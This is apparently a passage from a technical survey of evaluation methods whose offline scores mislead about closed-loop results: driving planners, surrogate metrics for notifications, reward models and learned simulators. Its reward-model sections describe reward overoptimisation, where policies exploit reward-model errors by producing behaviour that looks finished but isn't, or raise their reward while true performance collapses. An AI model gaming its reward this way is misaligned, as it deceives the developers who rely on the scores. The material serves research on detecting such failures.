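Training on artificial displacements didn't solve the problem. Gao and colleagues pushed their planner's car off course at junctions and trained the planner to return. It then recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a copy trained equally long without them. But its pass rate on ordinary turns didn't improve in any simulator, and on HUGSIM it was 17 percentage points lower. Examples from situations the planner had reached by itself were more useful, since leaving them out of training lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points in each simulator. A test that starts from displaced positions could have the same weakness, because a planner might get better at recovering from those positions without driving any better.

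These simulators also have problems. For each of five planners, the developers had used one of the three simulators to train it or report results. These planners passed an average of 64% of the turns in the simulator their developers had used and 36% in the other two. The three planners developed on AlpaSim, including garage and Gao and colleagues' own, did far better there than the other planners. No planner was developed on Odyssey. Among the released planners, garage passed the most turns there, but its lead over DrivoR is well within the margin of error. Replacing Odyssey's controller, the software that turns plans into steering and braking, halved the number of turns that one planner passed.

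The total scores can hide as much as an open-loop score does. WA-JEPA and garage both score 0.46 on HUGSIM, although WA-JEPA passes many more turns. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran complete tests in the same three simulators. DrivoR, which had the best score on NAVSIM's first version, came no higher than third in any of them, although two of its rivals had trained in AlpaSim. On HUGSIM, the driver-assistance system openpilot had the best collision-avoidance result, but it often stopped and completed only 22% of the route on average.

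### Forecasts judged by the planner that uses them

Many planners rely on a separate learned model to predict where other road users will go. Developers usually rank these prediction models by the distance between the predicted paths and the recorded ones. The leading models can differ by only centimetres.

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) connected several prediction models to two planners and had them drive in nuPlan. The simple planner uses only the most likely forecast for each road user. The contingency planner plans for several possible futures and delays choosing between them.

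| Prediction model | Average forecast error (m) | Driving score, simple planner | Driving score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.53 | 0.693 | 0.836 |
| MTR | 0.60 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| Autobot | 0.60 | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Autobot-Mini | 1.20 | 0.580 | 0.805 |

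MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and ranks fifth among the learned models by forecast error, but it produced the best driving with the contingency planner. With the simple planner, it only tied with MTR, as did basic forecasts that ignored the road and other traffic and had errors several times as large.

The test had 50 scenes, so a single collision changes the collision rate by 2 percentage points. With the contingency planner, MTR had collisions in four scenes and MTR-Mini in one. With the simple planner, MTR had collisions in six and MTR-Mini in eight. The results show that a lower forecast error didn't reliably produce better driving, but they don't establish that the smaller model is better.

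One likely reason is that the usual benchmark tests a single forecast per scene, while a car needs a new one many times a second. Autobot's forecasts changed about twice as much from one moment to the next as those of MTR or Wayformer. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that this forced the simple planner to keep changing its plan. The contingency planner seemed less sensitive to these changes, so the best prediction model may depend on the planner.

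Perfect forecasts can make a planner drive worse. Distelzweig and colleagues gave several planners the true future movements of nearby road users. The score of one planner, DTPP, fell from 68.2 to 64.0 on ordinary nuPlan scenarios and from 37.3 to 25.1 on a set of 80 harder ones. It scored even lower without any forecasts, at 54.8 and 21.7, so it did depend on them. DTPP learned to choose paths using its own imperfect forecasts, which may be why it chose worse paths when the forecasts were right. Both planners tested by Bouzidi and colleagues scored best with perfect forecasts, but those planners calculate paths by optimisation and had not been fitted to a particular model's errors.

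## Notifications chosen by a quick signal when the aim is a later sale

The driving recordings lacked the situations a bad planner would get into. A company that sends notifications can avoid such gaps by picking each user's message at random, so that every message reaches the same mix of people. It can still rank the messages incorrectly if it scores them by a quick signal when its aim is a later sale.

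Suppose an app for booking home repairs sends message A to 10,000 random users and message B to another 10,000. The company wants sales, which can take weeks, but it knows within hours who opened the message.

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who opened it | 3,000 (30%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Users who bought | 100 (1%) | 200 (2%) |
| Buyers among openers | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |
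| Buyers among non-openers | 10 of 7,000 (0.14%) | 80 of 9,000 (0.89%) |

Openers buy more often than non-openers after either message, and about nine times as often when the two groups are combined (5.25% against 0.56%). An analyst could therefore reasonably take opens as a sign of later sales, but message A gets more opens than B and sells half as much. Perhaps A is a teaser that makes people curious, while B states the offer and the price, so mostly serious customers open it and some buy without opening it.

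The error comes from scoring messages by opens instead of sales, not from the log. Overlap holds, and importance weighting would correctly estimate that a policy of always sending A gets 30% of its messages opened. More data would only make A, the wrong choice, look safer. After 100 users per message, the expected gap in opens is already 3.6 standard errors, while expected sales are one for A and two for B.

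Opens and sales are positively correlated across users, because people who open notifications are more likely to buy. But the correlation is negative across the two messages. A policy can choose the message but not the user, so the correlation across messages is what matters for ranking policies.

### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox. Here, the surrogate is opening the message. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a case from medicine. Regulators approved a drug that reduced ventricular arrhythmias, which are abnormal heart rhythms associated with cardiac death, but later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

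The message example fits a loose definition of the paradox, which only requires the surrogate to be associated with the outcome. Chen and colleagues used a stricter definition, which also requires the surrogate to have a positive effect on the outcome. Even then, the policy with more opens can produce fewer sales. Suppose messages affect sales only by getting people to open them, and opening never puts anyone off buying. Switching from B to A persuades 30 more browsers to open, none of whom would ever buy. But 5 customers who would have opened the message and bought under B don't open it under A, so they don't buy. Opens rise by 25 and sales fall by 5.

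*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. For the two messages, they amount to this:

- Openers buy at least as often as non-openers after each message.
- Users open A at least as often as B.
- Among users who did the same thing, whether opening or ignoring the message, those who got A buy at least as often as those who got B.

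The first two hold. The third fails for both openers (3% against 12%) and non-openers (0.14% against 0.89%). Checking it requires sales data for both messages, and the company had hoped not to wait for that data.

Without such data, the analyst has to rely on judgement. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions from the statistician Tyler VanderWeele. Could the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Could something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome are correlated? Could the treatment change the surrogate in people other than those whose outcome depends on the surrogate? For a teaser message, the answer to the last question is probably yes.

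### The Thumbtack study

Lee, Dash and colleagues studied this problem at Thumbtack, an online marketplace for local services, in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026). Thumbtack's notification system is a contextual bandit, a policy that picks one of several messages for each user and keeps learning from the rewards that follow. Sales happen too late for the policy to learn from them in time. In one of the paper's simulations, delaying the reward by 14 days kept the policy from settling on the best messages within 60 days. Teams therefore train such systems on a proxy signal that arrives sooner.

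To test the effect of a bad proxy, the researchers simulated messages with true purchase rates evenly spaced from 10% to 30%. The proxy was 1 for a buyer and 0 for anyone else, plus noise and a bonus that depended on the message and was largest for the worst one. The proxy's correlation with purchases was +0.77 across users and −1.0 across messages. A policy that maximised the proxy always sent the worst message, so it sold 50% less than choosing messages at random and 67% less than always sending the best one.

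Both correlations can hold at once because messages differ much less than users do. With five messages, neighbouring purchase rates are only 0.05 apart, so small bonuses can reverse the order of the average scores. A buyer still scores about 1 point more than a non-buyer who got the same message.

When the researchers instead gave the largest bonus to the best message, the correlation was +0.80 across users and +1.0 across messages, and the policy found the best message. The harmful proxy's correlation across users was nearly as high, at 0.77, so an analyst who looked only at users would see little difference between the two proxies.

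Checking the correlation across messages is better, but it can still miss the problem. Lee and colleagues recreated the paradox with public forest data, where a policy has to identify which of seven forest types covers each plot of land. The proxy was a classifier's confidence. Training the classifier with extra weight on rare types, a common remedy for unbalanced data, made the proxy favour those types too much. At the middle of five weight settings, the policy was already 27% less accurate than always picking the most common type, yet the correlation was still positive both across plots (+0.32) and across types (+0.21). The correlation across types turned negative only at the next setting.

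### Intervals that are too narrow

If a log contains $K$ messages sent equally often, a policy that always picks the same message for a given user will match the logged message in about one record in $K$. With five messages and 10,000 records, importance weighting can use only about 2,000 records. If 2% of users buy, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.6 percentage points either side of the estimate, which is too wide to detect an improvement from 2% to 2.2%.

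Analysts often measure uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the log, scoring the policy on each one, and measuring the spread of the scores. An easy mistake is to use the standard error of the average score instead, which makes the interval much too narrow. With 1,000 samples, this divides the spread by about 32. The interval shrinks to 0.02 points either side, and differences that are only noise look decisive. With correct intervals, Lee and colleagues found that none of the candidate rewards for Thumbtack's system beat the policy already in use.

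Fitted outcome models also give narrow intervals, but for another reason. The model predicts a result for every record, including those that don't match the policy, but the interval leaves out the model's bias. In a test on about 10,000 records from ZOZOTOWN, a fashion site, with around 80 items to recommend, the fitted model's interval for one policy's click rate ran from 0.438% to 0.474%, while the true rate was 0.420%. The importance-weighted intervals contained the true rate but were about 20 times as wide.

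### Two rewards that tie until a policy learns from them

A score on a fixed log can also hide how fast a policy learns. Lee and colleagues simulated two rewards that favoured the right message for each user. The system recorded one reward for every event and the other for only 10% of events. Training on the whole log produced the best policy with either reward, so their scores differed by 0.0 percentage points.

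The researchers then replayed the log one event at a time. Each policy picked a message and learned from the result if its pick matched the logged message. Early on, the policy with the frequent reward led the one with the rare reward by 50 percentage points, apparently in improvement over random choice. In a similar test with outside software, random choice earned 0.641 per event and the best possible policy earned 0.768. After 18,000 events, the policy with the frequent reward had closed 76% of that gap, and the policy with the rare reward had closed 39%.

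The tied scores were correct for the finished policies. But a live system also sends messages while it is still learning, and those count towards the true objective. If 200 events a day match the policy's choices, it gets 2,000 rewards to learn from in 10 days when the reward is recorded every time, but needs 100 days to get as many when the reward is recorded a tenth of the time.

### The live system

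Thumbtack's own data came from an experiment with about five messages, sent at random in nearly equal shares. The system had been learning from a same-day signal that correlated with sales across users. But across messages, the signal's rank correlation with sales over 30 days was about −0.80, so training on it steered the policy towards messages that led to lower sales. Counting the signal over a longer window made the correlation positive.

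Five messages are very few for such a conclusion. If the signal and sales were unrelated, there would still be about a 7% chance of a correlation of −0.80 or lower, because 8 of the 120 possible orderings of five messages give one. Lee and colleagues report a wide interval around the figure and treat it as a warning sign.

They later tested a system trained on a reward that had passed their checks and found no effect on the main business measure. In one group of users, where some messages worked better than others, the policy did 43% better than random assignment, but this was an exploratory subgroup finding. In the group that produced most of the sales, the messages performed too similarly for any choice of reward to matter much. The researchers didn't randomise users between the old reward and the new one, so nobody knows how many sales were lost by using the same-day signal.

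### Combining several early signals

One early signal can miss much of what a message does. Many companies therefore combine several into a surrogate index, a prediction of the later outcome fitted to older records. The analyst applies it to everyone in the new experiment and compares the averages. With $S$ for the early signals, $X$ for what the analyst knew about the user beforehand and $Y$ for the later outcome,

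$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb E[Y\mid S=s,X=x],\qquad \text{estimated effect}=\mathbb E[\mu(S,X)\mid \text{A}]-\mathbb E[\mu(S,X)\mid \text{B}].$$

If opens are the only signal, the index gets the two messages wrong. The combined log gives openers a 5.25% chance of buying and non-openers 0.56%. The predictions are

- A: 0.3 × 5.25% + 0.7 × 0.56% = 1.97%
- B: 0.1 × 5.25% + 0.9 × 0.56% = 1.03%

The true figures are 1% and 2%. The index relies on surrogacy, the assumption that a message affects sales only through whether the user opens it. That assumption fails here, since 3% of users who open A buy, compared with 12% of those who open B. It also failed in the short trial of the investing game.

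Adding another signal to the index could fix this. Suppose 5% of users who get message A ask for a quote within a day, compared with 10% of those who get message B. With either message, one in five of those who ask later buys, and nobody else does. An index that includes quote requests correctly predicts purchase rates of 1% for A and 2% for B.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that using more early signals leaves less room for effects that bypass them. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) illustrates this with a Californian job-assistance programme from the 1980s. The index came closer to the programme's true effect on employment in the ninth year when it used 32 quarters of data instead of 16, and closer still when it included earnings and welfare payments. However, 32 quarters of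 data take eight years to collect, so this index saves little time over waiting for the ninth-year result.

Adding signals may not help if something unrecorded affects both the signals and the outcome. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, tested this with data from a randomised trial of Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. They split the data randomly in two, hid the fourth-year earnings in one half and the treatment in the other, and used earnings and employment in years 2 and 3 as the early signals. Because the split was random, the relationship between early and late results was the same in both halves.

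The trial put the programme's effect at 15.30 dollars a week, while the surrogate index put it at 7.05. Hung and Chen think the gap arose from how the index treats low early earnings. Trainees earned less at first because they gave up work for a while to study, much as the investing policy gives up early rewards. Among people in general, however, low early earnings often reflect lower ability, which also reduces later earnings. The index got the sign right, but an error of this size can still change a ranking. For example, the index would place Job Corps below a rival programme whose effect it correctly measured as 10 dollars a week.

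Their own method uses background facts, such as whether a person had a high-school equivalency certificate, to account for unrecorded ability. It gave an estimate of 16.43 dollars, close to the trial's figure. But the standard error was 7.92 dollars, so the close match may be partly due to luck.

### Learning the relationship from past experiments

A company with many past experiments can study the correlation across policies directly by comparing each treatment's effect on the early signal with its effect on the later outcome. Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop where the industry experts preferred this method to fitting an index to ordinary user records, though few platforms have enough long experiments to use it.

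The correlation across users can get back in through noise. If chance puts slightly keener users in one group, that group clicks more and buys more, and the two estimated effects rise together even if the treatment did nothing. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, give the size of the error. For experiments with $n$ users split equally between two groups, on average,

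$$\text{covariance of estimated effects}=\text{covariance of true effects}+\frac{4}{n}\times\text{covariance across users}.$$

Suppose clickbait treatments raise clicks and reduce sales, so the true covariance is −2, and the covariance across users is 1 million in the same units. With 1 million users per experiment, the analyst gets −2 + 4 = +2, which has the wrong sign. With 4 million, the analyst gets −2 + 1 = −1. Running more experiments of the same size doesn't reduce the error.

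Bibaut and colleagues looked for this bias in 96 comparisons at Netflix. When they cut each experiment to 1 million users, the fitted slope between short-term and long-term effects was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. Subtracting an estimate of the noise term removed about 63% of the bias in the typical case. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), a company that makes no correction can also misrank its proxies, preferring one linked to the outcome mainly by noise.

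A relationship learned from past experiments can also stop holding once teams start trying to raise the signal. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of engagement after 7 days, which may have predicted engagement after 60 days in older experiments. A team could raise 7-day engagement by sending everyone a notification every seventh day, without making anyone more likely to stay.

### Reversals in field experiments

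The clearest documented reversal comes from Facebook, which limited some users' notifications to relevant ones, as Sigerson and colleagues report. These users at first spent less time on Facebook than the control group, but after a year they spent more. A short test scored by time spent would have led Facebook to reject the policy that did better. The early signal was the true objective measured too soon, so this case is closer to truncation than to scoring notifications by opens when the aim is sales.

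Meta (2022) switched from predicting clicks on Instagram notifications to estimating how much difference each notification would make. Choosing by predicted clicks favours people who click a lot, including those who would have opened the app anyway. With the new method, Meta sent far fewer notifications than with the click model and saw no decline in engagement.

Effects can also shrink without changing sign. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Pinterest experiment with badges in which the effect on daily active users fell from 7% to 2.5%. A rival feature with a steady effect of 4% would look worse than the badges in a short test but better in a long one. The workshop participants pointed out that surprising results attract more attention, so reversals of sign are probably rarer than published examples suggest.

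Google's research on advertising is a weaker example of a reversal. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, report that Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, with a positive effect on the business. They suggest that short tests might have favoured more ads, but they give no figure for any short-term loss. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) are more cautious in the abstract of the accompanying paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, where they describe the long-term effect of showing fewer ads as neutral or even positive.

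Google's method for measuring slow changes in behaviour would also work for notifications. After two groups have seen different numbers of ads for months, Google shows both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking must come from what the users have got used to. To follow the change as it happens, Google also gives the new ad policy to a fresh random set of users each day and compares them with users who have had it from the start, so the two sets differ only in their past exposure. In studies of ten changes to the ad system, typically lasting about three months, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level.

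## Reward models scored on other policies' behaviour

Thumbtack's teams chose their early signal by hand. Where no simple signal captures what people want, such as a helpful answer or a tidy stack of cups, developers often train a model to supply one. This is a reward model, which takes a situation and a policy's behaviour in it and returns a score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard way to train one for language. A person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. If the reward model gives the answers scores of $r_1$ and $r_2$, the first answer should win with probability

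$$p=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}.$$

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, imply that the first answer is chosen 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

Developers usually test a reward model on recorded comparisons that it wasn't trained on. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred behaviour the higher score. But the true objective is the performance of a policy trained to get high scores from it. That policy doesn't exist yet, so the test has to use behaviour from other policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls a full training run the gold standard but prohibitively expensive.

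### A behaviour missing from the log

Suppose a developer compares reward models X and Y using a log of failures, partial successes and successes. The log contains no behaviour that looks finished but isn't.

| Behaviour | True value | Score from X | Score from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Partial success | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Success | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Looks finished but isn't (not in the log) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

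X orders all three logged pairs correctly. Y orders two correctly, because it scores failure above partial success. But a policy that maximises X's score produces the fourth behaviour and earns 0, while a policy that maximises Y's score succeeds and earns 1.

Adding the fourth behaviour to the test only brings Y level with X. It creates two new pairs that have a correct order, one comparing the new behaviour with partial success and the other comparing it with success. X gets both wrong and Y gets one wrong, so each now has three out of five right. Accuracy counts all pairs equally, whereas a policy that fully maximises a score depends only on which behaviour scores highest.

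### Selecting answers or training on the score

There are two common ways to use a reward model. In best-of-$n$ selection, the policy makes $n$ attempts and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more common.

Suppose the starting policy fails 50% of the time, partly succeeds 30% of the time, succeeds 19% of the time and produces the fourth behaviour 1% of the time. The average true value of the selected attempt is then:

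| Attempts ($n$) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X selects | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Y selects | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With four attempts, the accuracy test picks the right reward model, X, because the fourth behaviour rarely comes up and X is better at telling partial successes from failures. With 16 or more attempts, Y is better. Researchers call it "reward overoptimisation" when the score keeps rising while the true value falls, as happens with X.

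Researchers measure how far a policy has moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing has changed. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang et al., 2025) gives the formula $\log n-(n-1)/n$ for best-of-$n$, which is 1.8 for 16 attempts and only 5.9 for 1,024. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further because each update builds on the last, and a behaviour that was once extremely rare can become the usual one. Developers often limit this by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward.

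### Learned rewards for robots

Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, compared offline tests with training results on a real robot arm. They started from Robometer, a reward model that estimates from video how much of a task a robot has completed. Because robot datasets contain mostly successes, they adapted copies of Robometer using examples of failure, which they call counterfactual data. These examples came from rollouts of a policy called π0, simulation, videos of people failing by hand, and an operator guiding the arm through mistakes.

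The test set had 250 episodes from five tasks, half produced by a policy called π0.5 and half by one called MolmoAct2. Neither is π0, the policy that supplied the rollout failures and that the researchers later trained. They used two offline metrics:

- Trajectory ranking is the rank correlation between the reward model's average score for each episode and a person's rating of how much the robot completed.
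- Success detection measures how often a successful episode scores higher than an unsuccessful one.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to improve π0 on three of the tasks, with 20 test trials per task for each reward model. The average success rate was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73.3% with the adapted versions.

The original Robometer on the cup-stacking task was the worst case in both the offline metrics and the robot results. It gave a score of about 0.5 before the robot had moved anything, because some cups were already stacked. It did poorly on both metrics, and training with it cut π0's success rate from 45% to 5%.

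Otherwise, the offline metrics predicted success after training poorly. Over the 15 combinations of reward model and task, the correlation with success was 0.40 for trajectory ranking and 0.24 for success detection, neither statistically significant. A person rated one failed pouring attempt 0.4, but the original Robometer gave it 0.77 because the cup had moved. The version adapted with simulated failures scored this attempt almost as inaccurately, yet training with it led to 60% success at pouring, compared with 35% for the original.

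Offline tests may still be useful despite this result. With only 15 points and a measured correlation of 0.40, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.75. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues also used offline scores to decide which adapted versions to try on the robot, which excluded the worst ones, and a narrower range of quality tends to lower a correlation. The training reward also included a person's judgement of whether each episode succeeded, which may have made up for some of the reward models' mistakes. The gap between 60% and 73.3% is only 8 successes in 60 trials, which could be luck.

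*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) found a much closer relationship. In three simulated tasks, it measured the average error of several versions of a reward model on held-out episodes, then trained policies with each version. Accuracy and policy performance had a correlation of 0.83. The versions ranged from a general-purpose model with no training on these tasks to a fully trained one, and differences that large are easier to detect. The test episodes also came from the same tasks as the training.

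Their results on a real robot point the same way. The table gives each reward model's average error on their benchmark, which uses a five-point scale, and the success rates in 20 trials after training:

| Source of reward | Benchmark error | Moving a toy | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
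| Person | – | 75% | 90% |

Only two reward models are compared here, so the matching order is weak evidence by itself, but the differences in success are large.

### RewardBench 2 and the policies trained afterwards

*RewardBench 2* is a much larger comparison for language models, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions from real users. Most prompts come with one correct answer and three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25% on them. The answers come from 20 different models and some human writers.

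Malik and colleagues first tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 selection on answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model. The tasks included mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 performance was 0.87.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The model's average score before training was 54.1. These are six of the 17:

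| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, with choices reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

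The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The reward model with the highest benchmark score improved the policy by 0.4 points, while one that scored 23 points lower improved it by 6.1.

Across all 17 reward models, the published scores show a correlation of +0.72 between the benchmark and PPO results. This depends on three reward models that the researchers deliberately trained on reversed choices. Without them, the benchmark's correlation with PPO results is −0.72, although its correlation with best-of-16 results is still +0.66. A developer who used the benchmark to choose among competent reward models would therefore have done better with best-of-16 but worse with PPO.

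Most of the reversal comes from differences in the reward models' base models and training prompts. Nine came from the Tulu family and were trained on prompts like those used for PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored about 60. Reward models built on Llama, or trained only on Skywork's prompts, produced worse policies. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour answers from their own base model's family, though they didn't show that this caused the poor results.

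The Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at selecting among the starting policy's answers, so their problems seem to begin once training changes the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

The same pattern appeared on other benchmarks, including the original RewardBench. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* had already reported that, among top reward models, scores on that benchmark correlated negatively with the performance of policies trained with those models.

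### Whose answers the test should use

One explanation, from *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that training applies a reward model only to the training prompts and the current policy's own answers, so its accuracy on other prompts and other models' answers may be misleading. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tested the effect of the prompts. Accuracy on 500 of the training prompts predicted which reward model would produce the better policy much more reliably than accuracy on RewardBench 2, which correlated negatively with the result.

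Kim and colleagues studied the effect of the answers, using 14 reward models and 16 ways of building a mathematics test. They compared each test with the degree of overoptimisation, which measures how far a reward model's scores diverge from true correctness as best-of-$n$ selection increases to 1,024 attempts. The table gives $r^2$, the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, with answers from one of their two policies:

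| Correct answer | Incorrect answers | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One from an early version of GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from GPT-4o, in different styles | 0.21 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from Gemma 2 27B | 0.50 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from Qwen1.5 7B | 0.68 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

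The first row follows the design of the mathematics questions in the original RewardBench. Human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could often pick the right answer by its length. Answers from many models work better, probably because they include more of the mistakes that a policy might make. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), an earlier paper by a different group, found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance. Its presentation slides recommend using a fixed budget for more answers per prompt rather than more prompts.

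The best test also depends on how developers will use the reward model. Kim and colleagues found that a test requiring the correct answer to score above every incorrect one predicted best-of-$n$ results well but PPO results less well. One test had an $r^2$ above 0.83 with PPO performance, while another that tracked overoptimisation more closely reached only 0.74.

### More accurate judges that trained worse policies

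Some reward models are language models that write out a verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared creative-writing judges that reason before answering with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on recorded pairs of stories at every model size.

Each kind of judge was then used to train policies. At every step, the policy wrote two new stories, the judge picked one, and training made stories like it more likely. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced the policy with the better peak performance, even though they were less accurate. Similarly, within a single reasoning judge's training run, a version saved at 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version at 82.3%.

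However, the larger language model that decided which policy was better also answered immediately and came from the same model family, so it may have shared the winning judges' biases. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the policy trained by the immediate-answer judge in 42, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the winning policy's stories began with the same line, so a high rating didn't mean varied writing. The two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods, so the results don't show that reasoning itself was harmful.

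*R-Align* (2026) reports a larger difference between two judges that scored similarly on three benchmarks. A Qwen3-8B policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving on tests of general knowledge, science, coding and following instructions. When RRM-32B was the judge, the policy's test results collapsed while its reward kept rising, much like the decline under X. The policy and the better judge come from the same model family, so the effect that Malik and colleagues found may have contributed to the difference.

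### Checking the reward while the policy changes

Accuracy can still predict training results when the test resembles the training. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy to operate Android phones with four sources of reward:

| Source of reward | Accuracy | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% |
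| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen | 88.8% | 39.9% |

The last two had equal accuracy but made different mistakes. When GPT-5.2 judged a run successful, it was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for Qwen. Mistaking a failed run for a success rewards the policy for failing, as X does with the fourth behaviour. The difference in success rates is only suggestive, because the final versions of the two policies, unlike their best versions, tied on the full set of tasks.

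Policies don't always overoptimise their reward models. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a reward model whose score estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Throughout 100 training steps, its average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy of the policy's answers, so the policy didn't learn to get undeserved rewards. This check was possible because an answer key covered all 25,600 answers. A longer run, or a task without an answer key, might turn out differently.

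A developer can also update the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's answers becomes unreliable for later versions of the policy. Its method periodically retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, using importance weights for the current policy. This improved results in summarisation and chatbot training.

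This still requires overlap. If the original comparisons don't include the behaviour that looks finished but isn't, X may keep scoring it at 1.0 after retraining. The developer would then need to collect and label new behaviour from the current policy. The same applies to a policy that learns to exploit errors in a learned simulator.

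## Ranking policies inside a learned simulator

A developer can learn the whole environment instead of only the reward. A learned simulator, also called a world model, predicts the reward and the next situation after any action. The developer fits it to the rollouts of some policies, then runs other policies inside it. The test is closed loop because each policy responds to the simulator's previous prediction. The fitted table in the investing game was a tiny simulator of this kind, and CausalSim is one for network speeds.

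Small prediction errors can build up over hundreds of steps, so a policy's simulated value is often far from its real one. This matters for ranking only if the errors differ between policies. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) shows what that difference depends on.

### The error in the gap between two policies

Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the discounted total reward that policy $\pi$ really earns from situation $s$ onward, and $\hat V^\pi(s)$ the total it earns in the simulator. Each is the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the situation that follows. Subtracting one from the other gives

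$$V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)=\mathbb E\Big[b^\pi(s,a)+\gamma\big(V^\pi(s')-\hat V^\pi(s')\big)\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the real next situation and $b^\pi$ is the simulator's error for a single step:

$$b^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\Big(\mathbb E_{\text{real}}\,\hat V^\pi(s')-\mathbb E_{\text{sim}}\,\hat V^\pi(s')\Big).$$

The first part is the error in the reward, and the second is the error in predicting the next situation, measured in value. Suppose a robot falls over, but the simulator predicts that it stays upright. If the value in the simulator is 5 for a fallen robot and 20 for a standing one, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the second part is 0.9 × (5 − 20) = −13.5. If the two situations had equal value, the second part would be zero.

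The right-hand side of the first equation contains the same difference in values one step later, so the equation can be applied again and again. The total error is then the sum of the one-step errors, with weights of 1, $\gamma$, $\gamma^2$ and so on. These weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so with $d^\pi$ for the policy's occupancy in the real environment (discounted in the same way),

$$J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[b^\pi].$$

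Writing this for policies A and B and subtracting gives the error in the gap between them:

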